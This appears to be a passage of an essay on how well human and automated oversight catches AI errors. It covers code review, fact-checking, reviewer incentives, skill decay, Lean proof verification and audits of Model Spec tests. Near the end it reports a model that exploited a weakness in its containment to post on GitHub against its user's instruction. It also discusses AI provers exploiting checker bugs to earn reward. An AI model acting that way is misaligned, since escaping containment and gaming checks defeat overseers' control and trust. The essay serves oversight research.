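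The evidence about where people looked is clearer. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, but different reviewers chose more of the same lines. Together, the reviewers who had ChatGPT's review covered 23% fewer lines than those who started from scratch. A second reviewer who starts from the same list is therefore likely to add less than one who starts without it. This suggests that ChatGPT's review affects whether people find the faults it didn't flag, but the study didn't measure that. The reviewers still looked for issues themselves, adding an average of 4.7 to the ones they kept from ChatGPT.

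Like AI, file order and existing comments can steer a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people, who found more bugs in the files they saw first. In another experiment they cite, with 85 people, a reviewer's existing comments helped participants find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. So flagging one fault may sometimes help reviewers find similar faults that were not flagged.

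In this small experiment, the odds of finding an added fault were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, after adjusting for differences between programs and developers. But the margin of error runs from about half the odds to double. The developers were also new to the tool and might have used it better with practice. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own. This would not save time, but the developers who started from the AI's review did not save time either.

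### What review agents find in 2026

AI reviewers now catch far more than 42% of faults, even on a harder test. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that someone later confirmed and fixed. A bug counted as found if it appeared among an agent's first five comments. The best agent in February 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.7% of the bugs. By July, one using Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%.

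When coverage is that high, relying on the AI reduces the total share of faults found by less. Suppose a reviewer keeps every fault the AI correctly flags and finds only 14% of the rest. If the AI covers 42% of the faults, the reviewer finds 50% in all, the same as the developers who worked from scratch. If it covers 72%, the reviewer finds 76%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different kinds of fault, but it shows how a reviewer could miss the same share of unflagged faults and still find many more faults overall.

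Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change went into the program and missed the rest. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It would therefore have been a real help to those reviewers, but it was more likely to miss the bugs that they had missed too. Radiologists and their software also overlap in what they miss. The benchmark leaves out bugs that no one has found, and agents may well do worse on those.

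Yang and colleagues found that the agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader can understand only by looking at other parts of the program. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, where such bugs were more common, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Some agents also relied on misleading comments in the code. A reviewer who knows this can take more care with large changes that affect several parts of a program, although these changes also take the longest to check.

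These tests had no human reviewer, so they measure which bugs an agent catches, not what people do about the ones it misses. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh who use AI to write code. All but one reported accepting AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure does not show how often this happens, and most programmers could say the same of code written by a colleague. Developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, which is encouraging, though both measures are self-reported.

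Reviewers look at code for longer when they are told that an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on a passage when it had the label, up to 60% more for one complicated passage of 25 lines. Their eyes moved in steps of the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take to mean that the label did not make them read more closely.

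The label works like a flag, so participants may have paid less attention to the unlabelled code in the same file. Khojah and colleagues did not test this, because they compared only the passages that had a label for some participants and none for others. They also did not measure how many faults people found. In an earlier experiment that they cite, reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests, which would make them more likely to miss faults that the tests do not cover.

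### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A company could also divide the work, so that people judge only the cases the AI finds difficult. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Specially trained raters had already settled whether each sentence was accurate. The procedure had four steps:

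1. An AI fact-checker split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence.
2. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, after a program had discarded any badly formatted attempts. The share of the remaining attempts that agreed with it became the AI's confidence.
3. If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's answer stood.
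4. If not, several people recruited online judged the sentence, and the majority decided.

People judged 280 of the sentences, about 15%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority judgment of unaided people was right on 71.3%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Divided by confidence, people unaided | 89.3% |
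| Divided by confidence, people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The evidence explains only part of the last gain, of two points, because many of the people who saw it had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice improves this kind of judgement. In a later round with practised raters, the divided arrangement reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

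The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 it was uncertain about, and it was confident about the other 125. In the best arrangement, no one checks those 125, and they make up about three quarters of the remaining errors. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence correctly, accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

The 125 errors are a direct count of the AI's mistakes on the confident sentences, which people did not see. Giving those sentences to people as well would have corrected some of these errors but added many more, because the AI was right about 92% of the time and the majority answer from unaided people about 82%. Reducing the errors would require another way to tell which of the AI's confident answers are wrong.

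### Verdicts mislead people more than evidence does

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping the people who judged the uncertain sentences, showing each group different parts of the AI's work. A tenth group saw none of it. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority. The paper does not include the tenth group's accuracy on sentences the AI misjudged, but the other averages imply it.

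| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| These, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better if the AI was right and much worse if it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they still did better if the AI was right, and did not do measurably worse if it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. The misleading effect of a verdict alone was close to statistically significant, but did not reach it.

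This is probably because an AI can find the right web page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A program had checked that the quotations matched their sources word for word, so raters could use them even when the AI's conclusion was wrong, as it was for two in five of these 280 sentences. People who saw only the evidence had to reach their own verdict, which took longer than judging the sentence unaided.

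Neither warnings nor practice solved the problem. Raters saw warnings in several places on the display that the AI's work could be misleading, and their instructions were to use it only as far as they thought it valid. In the later round, the full display with a confidence score still lowered practised raters' accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because the raters had improved, the AI's good answers could help them less, but its bad answers could still do as much harm.

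Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring the harm from relying on AI, because an unaided group judged the same sentences. But it measures how people respond to a wrong verdict, which is a stronger signal than a missing flag. It also pools two kinds of mistake. Calling a false sentence accurate is like missing a fault, while calling a true one inaccurate is a false alarm. People may respond to these differently, as Liu and Gao found with AI reviewers of code.

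### When people only get a number

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about helping people with the uncertain cases. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. Some also saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

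In a first experiment, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. They did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was outside that range. A second experiment compared several ways of using this result.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
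| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high helped. Showing people its estimates for the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The small gain is unsurprising, because a 57% estimate that a statement is true gives the reader almost no information.

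The Google DeepMind study also found that a verdict with a confidence score brought no significant improvement on the uncertain cases. Giving people evidence did help, but Agarwal and colleagues did not offer any (their AI had no access to the internet). Together, the two studies suggest that an unsure AI can still help a person by doing research, but that its opinion is of little use.

They differ more on whether people trust AI too much. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, people would have done better to follow the AI whenever it was confident, but they often overrode it. The researchers traced this mainly to people's faith in their own knowledge. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. People can apparently check less carefully because of an AI and still override it, since the same participants spent about 40% less time on a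 statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

The researchers estimate that the drop in effort did little harm to accuracy, but their estimate depends on a model of how people combine their own knowledge with the AI's. The main comparisons also do not separate the statements the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they suggest, but do not prove, that spending less time made people miss some of the AI's errors.

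### What it costs to pay for vigilance

If people check an AI's work less carefully when it is usually right, an employer could pay them to check more carefully. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this gets more expensive as the AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, an organisation might then rationally delay adopting a better AI, do without human oversight, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

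Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose an AI's output is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong output with probability e, and the effort costs the reviewer ½e². The employer pays R for each output that is correct in the end. The reviewer then chooses e to maximise

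R(1 − p + pe) − ½e²

The best choice is e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must therefore pay R = 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Total pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

In every row, the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output. Nearly all the money is spent on outputs that were already correct before review. Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the pay per output rises tenfold and the reviewer catches a tenth as many errors, so the pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold.

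Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, even a more elaborate one such as a bonus for high average accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer. But for a reviewer who does not mind risk, the minimum they prove for these rules rises by only half, instead of tenfold, when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The pay actually needed could be anywhere above that minimum.

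The proof also applies only when pay depends on whether the final output is correct. In the example, the employer could instead offer a bounty of 50 for each AI error that the reviewer corrects. With an error rate of 1%, this would buy the same effort for an average of 0.25 per output, and the employer would have to verify only the corrections the reviewer claimed. But the reviewer would earn nothing on 199 outputs out of 200, and many people would want extra pay to accept such an uncertain income. Yin and colleagues propose a steadier version, in which the employer adds wrong outputs on purpose and pays a bonus for correcting them.

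Keeping people vigilant also costs less if they know where the AI is weak. Suppose the 1% of outputs that are wrong all fall within a recognisable 5% of the work. The error rate there is 20%, and a payment of 2.5 per correct output is enough to get the same effort that would otherwise require 50. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative likewise advises organisations to favour AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Dividing cases by confidence helps show where the AI is weak. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the uncertain sentences and 8% of the confident ones.

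All of this assumes that people check more carefully when they are paid to, and that they find more errors as a result. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Among unaided raters, accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61% to 67%, which was only just statistically significant. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided. Errors were common in this study, so their rarity cannot explain the gap. The bonus may have been too small, or the raters may have tried hard and been persuaded by the AI anyway. The model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame, which presumably lead many reviewers to keep checking without a bonus.

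### Keeping the ability to check

Even a well-paid reviewer needs to know how to find the errors, and that skill fades without practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. Its staff work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The share of errors they detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

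where K is the staff's skill, C is what the checker contributes, and 0.25 is what an untrained person can tell. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. When the checker is down, C is zero.

Skill and the checker's strength (C) are added together under the square root, so an extra unit of skill raises detection less when the checker is strong. For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit raises detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (C = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (C = 16). An organisation that considers costs will therefore pay for less practice when it has the strong checker. Gan and Gan simulated the result after a long period without interruptions.

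| Checker's contribution (C) | Skill kept (K) | Errors detected with the checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over the long run, counting interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. But during interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. Its staff are out of practice because keeping them in practice would cost more than it saves, even though the model assumes that nobody is careless or short-sighted and that the organisation bears the full cost of every error.

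These results come from a calculation with chosen numbers, so they do not measure what happens to any real reviewer. The model also assumes that the checker fails completely and that the organisation knows at once. A gap in the checker's coverage could be worse than this if no one noticed it, because retraining would not begin, or better if it were permanent and well known, because people would keep getting practice with errors of that kind.

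How much people learn from checking work that turns out to be correct makes a large difference. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a result by Singh and colleagues on the share of cases, h, that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from dealing with a failure, and γ is how fast skill fades. The share of cases people have to do by hand rises as the AI becomes more reliable. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.1, the share is 50% when the AI fails one time in ten and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred.

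This version assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* shows that the share still rises with reliability as long as people learn less from checking a correct output than from dealing with a failure. But the rise can be very small. If they learn half as much from checking a correct output, the share in this example goes from 15% to 17%. The size of the problem therefore depends on this ratio, which someone would have to measure for each kind of work.

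The evidence that skill fades in practice is mostly indirect. The fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, may reflect lost attention rather than lost skill. Gan and Gan also cite a study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total experience did.

Some regulators already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass a test every year. Gan and Gan would apply similar rules to people who check AI, but would base the minimum on how many errors they need to catch unaided instead of on hours. In their example, requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the strong checker adds about 15% to the organisation's costs. A cheaper measure for an emergency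 is to let people raise more false alarms. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of errors it catches when the checker first fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

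## Machine-checked proofs: certainty about the proof, none about the question

The AI reviewers and fact-checkers in the previous section missed many of the errors they were meant to catch, but a proof checker almost never misses an error in a proof. It is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the definitions and a few axioms. If the proof passes, people can rely on the theorem without reading the proof.

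But the checker cannot check whether the formal statement of the theorem means what people intended or, when the theorem is about software, whether the real computer and network behave as the proof assumes. Nearly all the faults left in verified work should therefore be in these uncovered parts. Two studies of verified software looked for such faults.

### Faults in verified software

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with compilers from ten other teams. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for outputs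 that differed from the majority's. In three years they reported more than 325 compiler faults.

Eight of these were in CompCert, not counting a handful of crashes. Six were in the front end, which the proof did not cover, and made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One test program checked whether −1 was at most a quantity that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated this as false. The other two came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction, so the proof was valid for a slightly more permissive processor than the real one.

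Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no faults in the part that optimises programs, although they found faults in that part of every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence because they had designed their testing tool, Csmith, to test that part. Csmith tested front ends less thoroughly, so CompCert's front end may have had more faults than the six they found.

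Testing also greatly improved LLVM, an unverified compiler. Version 1.9 produced wrong code for 0.21% of Csmith's programs. The rate rose in some later versions but was down to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the reported faults. That rate applies only to the kinds of program Csmith generated, which at the time had no recursion or floating-point numbers.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. For more than eight months they read the code and specifications and ran tests that duplicated network messages or left disk writes unfinished, and they found 16 faults.

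| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that keep the servers consistent (verified) | 0 | – |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out a request twice still passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crash of the prover counts as a pass |
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A repeated message overwrites newer data |

One of the 11 faults in the connecting layer involved code generated from a verified function. The function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

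The crash in the table resembles the failure Jeon described, in which a release gate passed programs when its checks had not run. A build program stopped reading the verifier's messages at a line reporting no errors and missed the later line that reported the prover's crash. It then reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. This could easily happen because the software package included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

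To demonstrate one of the specification faults, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a server so that it could carry out the same request twice. The altered server still passed verification. The server's developers replied that the specification had never ruled this out, and added a comment saying so. They agreed with Fonseca and colleagues about what the proof established, but not about what a user would expect from it.

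Neither specification fault made the existing servers misbehave, because the programmers had written correct code anyway. Verified code can violate its intended specification only if the code has a mistake and the written specification or the tools have a gap in the same place. Fonseca and colleagues think this double protection helps explain why they found no faults in the protocols.

Protocols account for few of the faults in ordinary systems. In a sample of 555 fault reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocol, while 390 concerned storage or management tools. Verifying only the protocol would have covered about 2% of the reported faults.

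### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A theorem in pure mathematics makes no assumptions about networks or disks, so the main risk is stating it wrongly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Written in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. Its negation would be easy to prove, and a careless reader might take that valid proof as a refutation of Fermat.

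A wrong statement can also be too easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The first is faithful, the second is false because it omits the condition that the set is nonempty, and the third is trivially true but has nothing to do with maxima. An AI prover would fail to prove the second but would prove the third at once.

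Trying to prove a statement is therefore a partial check on the translation. It tends to expose mistakes that make the statement false, but not those that make it easier. Suppose an AI translates 100 true theorems and gets 20 wrong, making ten false and ten too easy. If a prover succeeds on half of the faithful statements and nine of the ten easy ones, it produces 49 valid proofs, but nine of them (18%) prove the wrong theorem. A better prover that succeeds on 90% of both kinds produces 81 valid proofs, of which nine (11%) still prove the wrong theorem.

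The risk of proving the wrong statement is greatest for famous open problems. If there is a 1% chance that a conjecture's formal statement is accidentally easy, and a 1% chance that a prover can prove the real conjecture, then a new proof is about as likely to be of the wrong statement as of the right one. Someone has to read the formal statement to find out which one was proved.

Collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers contain many wrong statements. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five such benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could prove that something was wrong, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a theorem that relies on them is worthless.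 These counts are not an error rate, since many problems appear in several variants and some warnings are false alarms.

Many of the warnings come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other faults come from the original problem. One benchmark swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so even a perfect translation would preserve the mistake.

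Such faults can lower an AI's score as well as raise it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that errors such as missing brackets made 16 of the 488 problems in a widely used benchmark impossible for any prover to solve as written.

### How often AI mistranslates a statement

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and test its translations in Lean. It produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed. Two AI judges accepted 131 of these as faithful. Human reviewers checked the 67 rejected translations and agreed that 54 were wrong. A human audit of a sample suggested that about 4% of the accepted translations were also wrong, so roughly 30% of the translations that compiled did not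 match the textbook statements.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% from each. A further review found that only four of the 54 rejected translations were wrong, or about 1% of all the translations that compiled. The review did not look for errors among the accepted translations. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly grading its own work.

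Feedback from Lean was the most useful of the GPT-5.2 agent's tools. It raised the share of faithful translations by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on how strict the judges were. But nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of it were unfaithful, even though they looked plausible. When Lean rejects a statement, the agent can change it until it compiles, and the new version may no longer state the original theorem.

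The low error rate of the newest models may not extend to research mathematics. Textbook statements mostly use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines. In newer areas, the AI may also have to write the definitions. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), earlier measures of faithfulness did not test whether definitions match. In a pilot study with graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of an AI system's translations changed the statement's meaning.

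Automatic methods can find some of these errors. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests each translation against a set of auxiliary theorems, and notes that a wrong statement could pass every test in an earlier method of this kind. Other methods try to prove that a translation is equivalent to a trusted one, but can reject correct translations that are formulated differently.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

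In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI, of which about 45% came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls "an impressive achievement" but not the main result, so the argument for the full conjecture has not been machine-checked.

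Readers can easily take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked this paper", but OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main theorem. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Xena said in November that nobody had yet carried out all the necessary checks for many of OpenAI's papers, although the author had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

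### The Riemann hypothesis in about twenty lines

Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and he published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where the zeta function, closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, can equal zero. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

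1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. A separate file stated the hypothesis using Mathlib alone, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check guards against a theorem that looks right but depends on a definition changed somewhere in the 17 million lines. The first check was possible because Mathlib's statement existed before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made it easier to prove, deliberately or by accident.

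In ordinary language, Mathlib's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is ½, unless s is a negative even number or 1. The function is zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false without the first exception.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how the first formal statement, written by an expert, left out the exception for s = 1. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, found the omission by reading the statement. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the value is about −0.977, so the omission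 was harmless.

Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no statement of this, so the release supplied its own. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland removed conditions from the statements one at a time to see what each was for. It counts 24 lines that a person must read to trust the results, including the list of axioms.

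The fourth check dealt with faults in the checkers themselves. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and in other proof checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker proved never to accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. It was one of two such checkers used on the Riemann proof.

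*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it could not handle one construction in the proof. A newer version accepted the proof. Unlike the build program that reported a crash as a pass, the older version kept "cannot check" separate from both "valid" and "invalid".

Accounts differ on whether AI provers exploit bugs in proof checkers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to use any loophole that earns a reward. They cite at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in an older version of Lean. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless someone asked it to. Both can be right, because training can favour proofs that happen to trigger a bug even if the model never tried to find one.

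### Whether people read the statement

Machine-checking a proof could make people read the statement more carefully, because they no longer have to read the proof, or less carefully, if they take "checked in Lean" as a guarantee of the whole result. None of these works tested whether people are better or worse at spotting a wrong statement when a checked proof is attached, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

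The case of the Riemann hypothesis supports the first possibility. Many people could read 24 lines in a day, though no one could have read 17 million. The hypothesis was also the most famous open problem in mathematics, and its statement was short and used definitions that experts had already examined.

People have looked less closely at longer or less famous statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues think many researchers treated Lean benchmarks as "self-verifying" because a machine checked every proof. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the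 list.

Xena argues that the proof itself is the best evidence for that statement. This is reasonable for many errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than it should be, and the proof would not reveal the error.

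*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Wrong definitions could cause such damage. A theorem that is weaker than intended cannot make later proofs invalid, because Lean lets those proofs use only the theorem as stated. But a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and all of their proofs can still pass.

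## Random audits and planted faults: measuring what the checks miss

People who certify a computer-checked proof can list the lines that the proof checker cannot judge. People who oversee an AI model seldom have such a list, but they can start one by comparing the rules they want the model to follow with the tests they run.

### Counting the tests for each rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document of rules for its models, including whose instructions prevail when they conflict. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for these rules that OpenAI released in March 2026. The set has 596 short conversations, each written to test one of 225 clauses. An AI grader scores the model's reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

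A coverage map lists the rules with the number of tests for each. It is easy to make here because every test is labeled with the identifier of its clause. OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the guide to the code, explains how to run the tests for a single clause. Without such labels, someone has to write tests rule by rule. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts.

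OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that made the value of a map clear. A model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions told participants to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that kept it from outside systems, then posted on GitHub.

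An analysis posted on a forum that July counted the public tests for the clauses that seemed to apply.

| Part of the Model Spec | Public tests |
|---|---|
| General clause on following all applicable instructions | 47 |
| Clause on users implicitly giving authority to documents and other tool outputs | 0 |
| Four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects | 0 |

OpenAI's pages do not list the number of tests per clause, but they are consistent with these figures. The general clause's 47 tests are far above the average of 2.6, but Guo and Wolfe use that clause as their example of what the suite tests. They also say that the public tests cover only text conversations, and that OpenAI uses internal tests for models that act through tools. A zero in the table therefore means only that no public test exists. The internal tests did not prevent the failure either, since OpenAI reports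 that its existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

According to the forum analysis, the second clause governed the case. OpenAI had arguably given the contest's instructions some authority by asking the model to enter. But under the rules, an explicit instruction from the user also outranks anything in a document, so the model broke the general clause too, which had 47 tests. Those tests are short, and Guo and Wolfe describe the suite's scenarios as simple and everyday. The failure happened during a long task, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A finer map would divide each clause by situation, such as how long the model has been working and whether it can undo the action, and all 47 tests might then fall into one or two cells.

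A map also can't show how well each test works. A model that breaks a clause in one situation out of five would still pass one test in each of three different situations about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). OpenAI ran each test 20 times for its published results, but repeating a conversation does not test a new situation. The grader can also be wrong. To check this, Guo and Wolfe's team wrote replies that people labelled compliant or not, and compared the grader's verdicts with the labels.

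Maps also go out of date when the rules change, because a new clause has no tests until someone writes them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the rules in August and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Random audits

To find out how many faults get past the checks, someone has to examine work that no check has flagged. In a random audit, the auditor picks unflagged items at random and examines them thoroughly. The auditor has to recognise a fault but doesn't have to predict its kind, so an audit can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

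Suppose an auditor examines 60 random items and finds nothing wrong. If a share r of the items were faulty, this would happen with probability (1 − r)⁶⁰. That probability falls to 5% when r is 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the items are faulty. After n clean checks, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

Audits are poor at ruling out rare faults. By the same formula, it takes about 300 clean checks to put the rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to put it below one in 10,000. If an AI agent breaks out of its barrier in one session out of 10,000, an auditor who reads 60 sessions has a 99.4% chance of seeing no such case. The formula assumes that the auditor never misses a fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit after 60 clean checks is about 10% rather than 5%.

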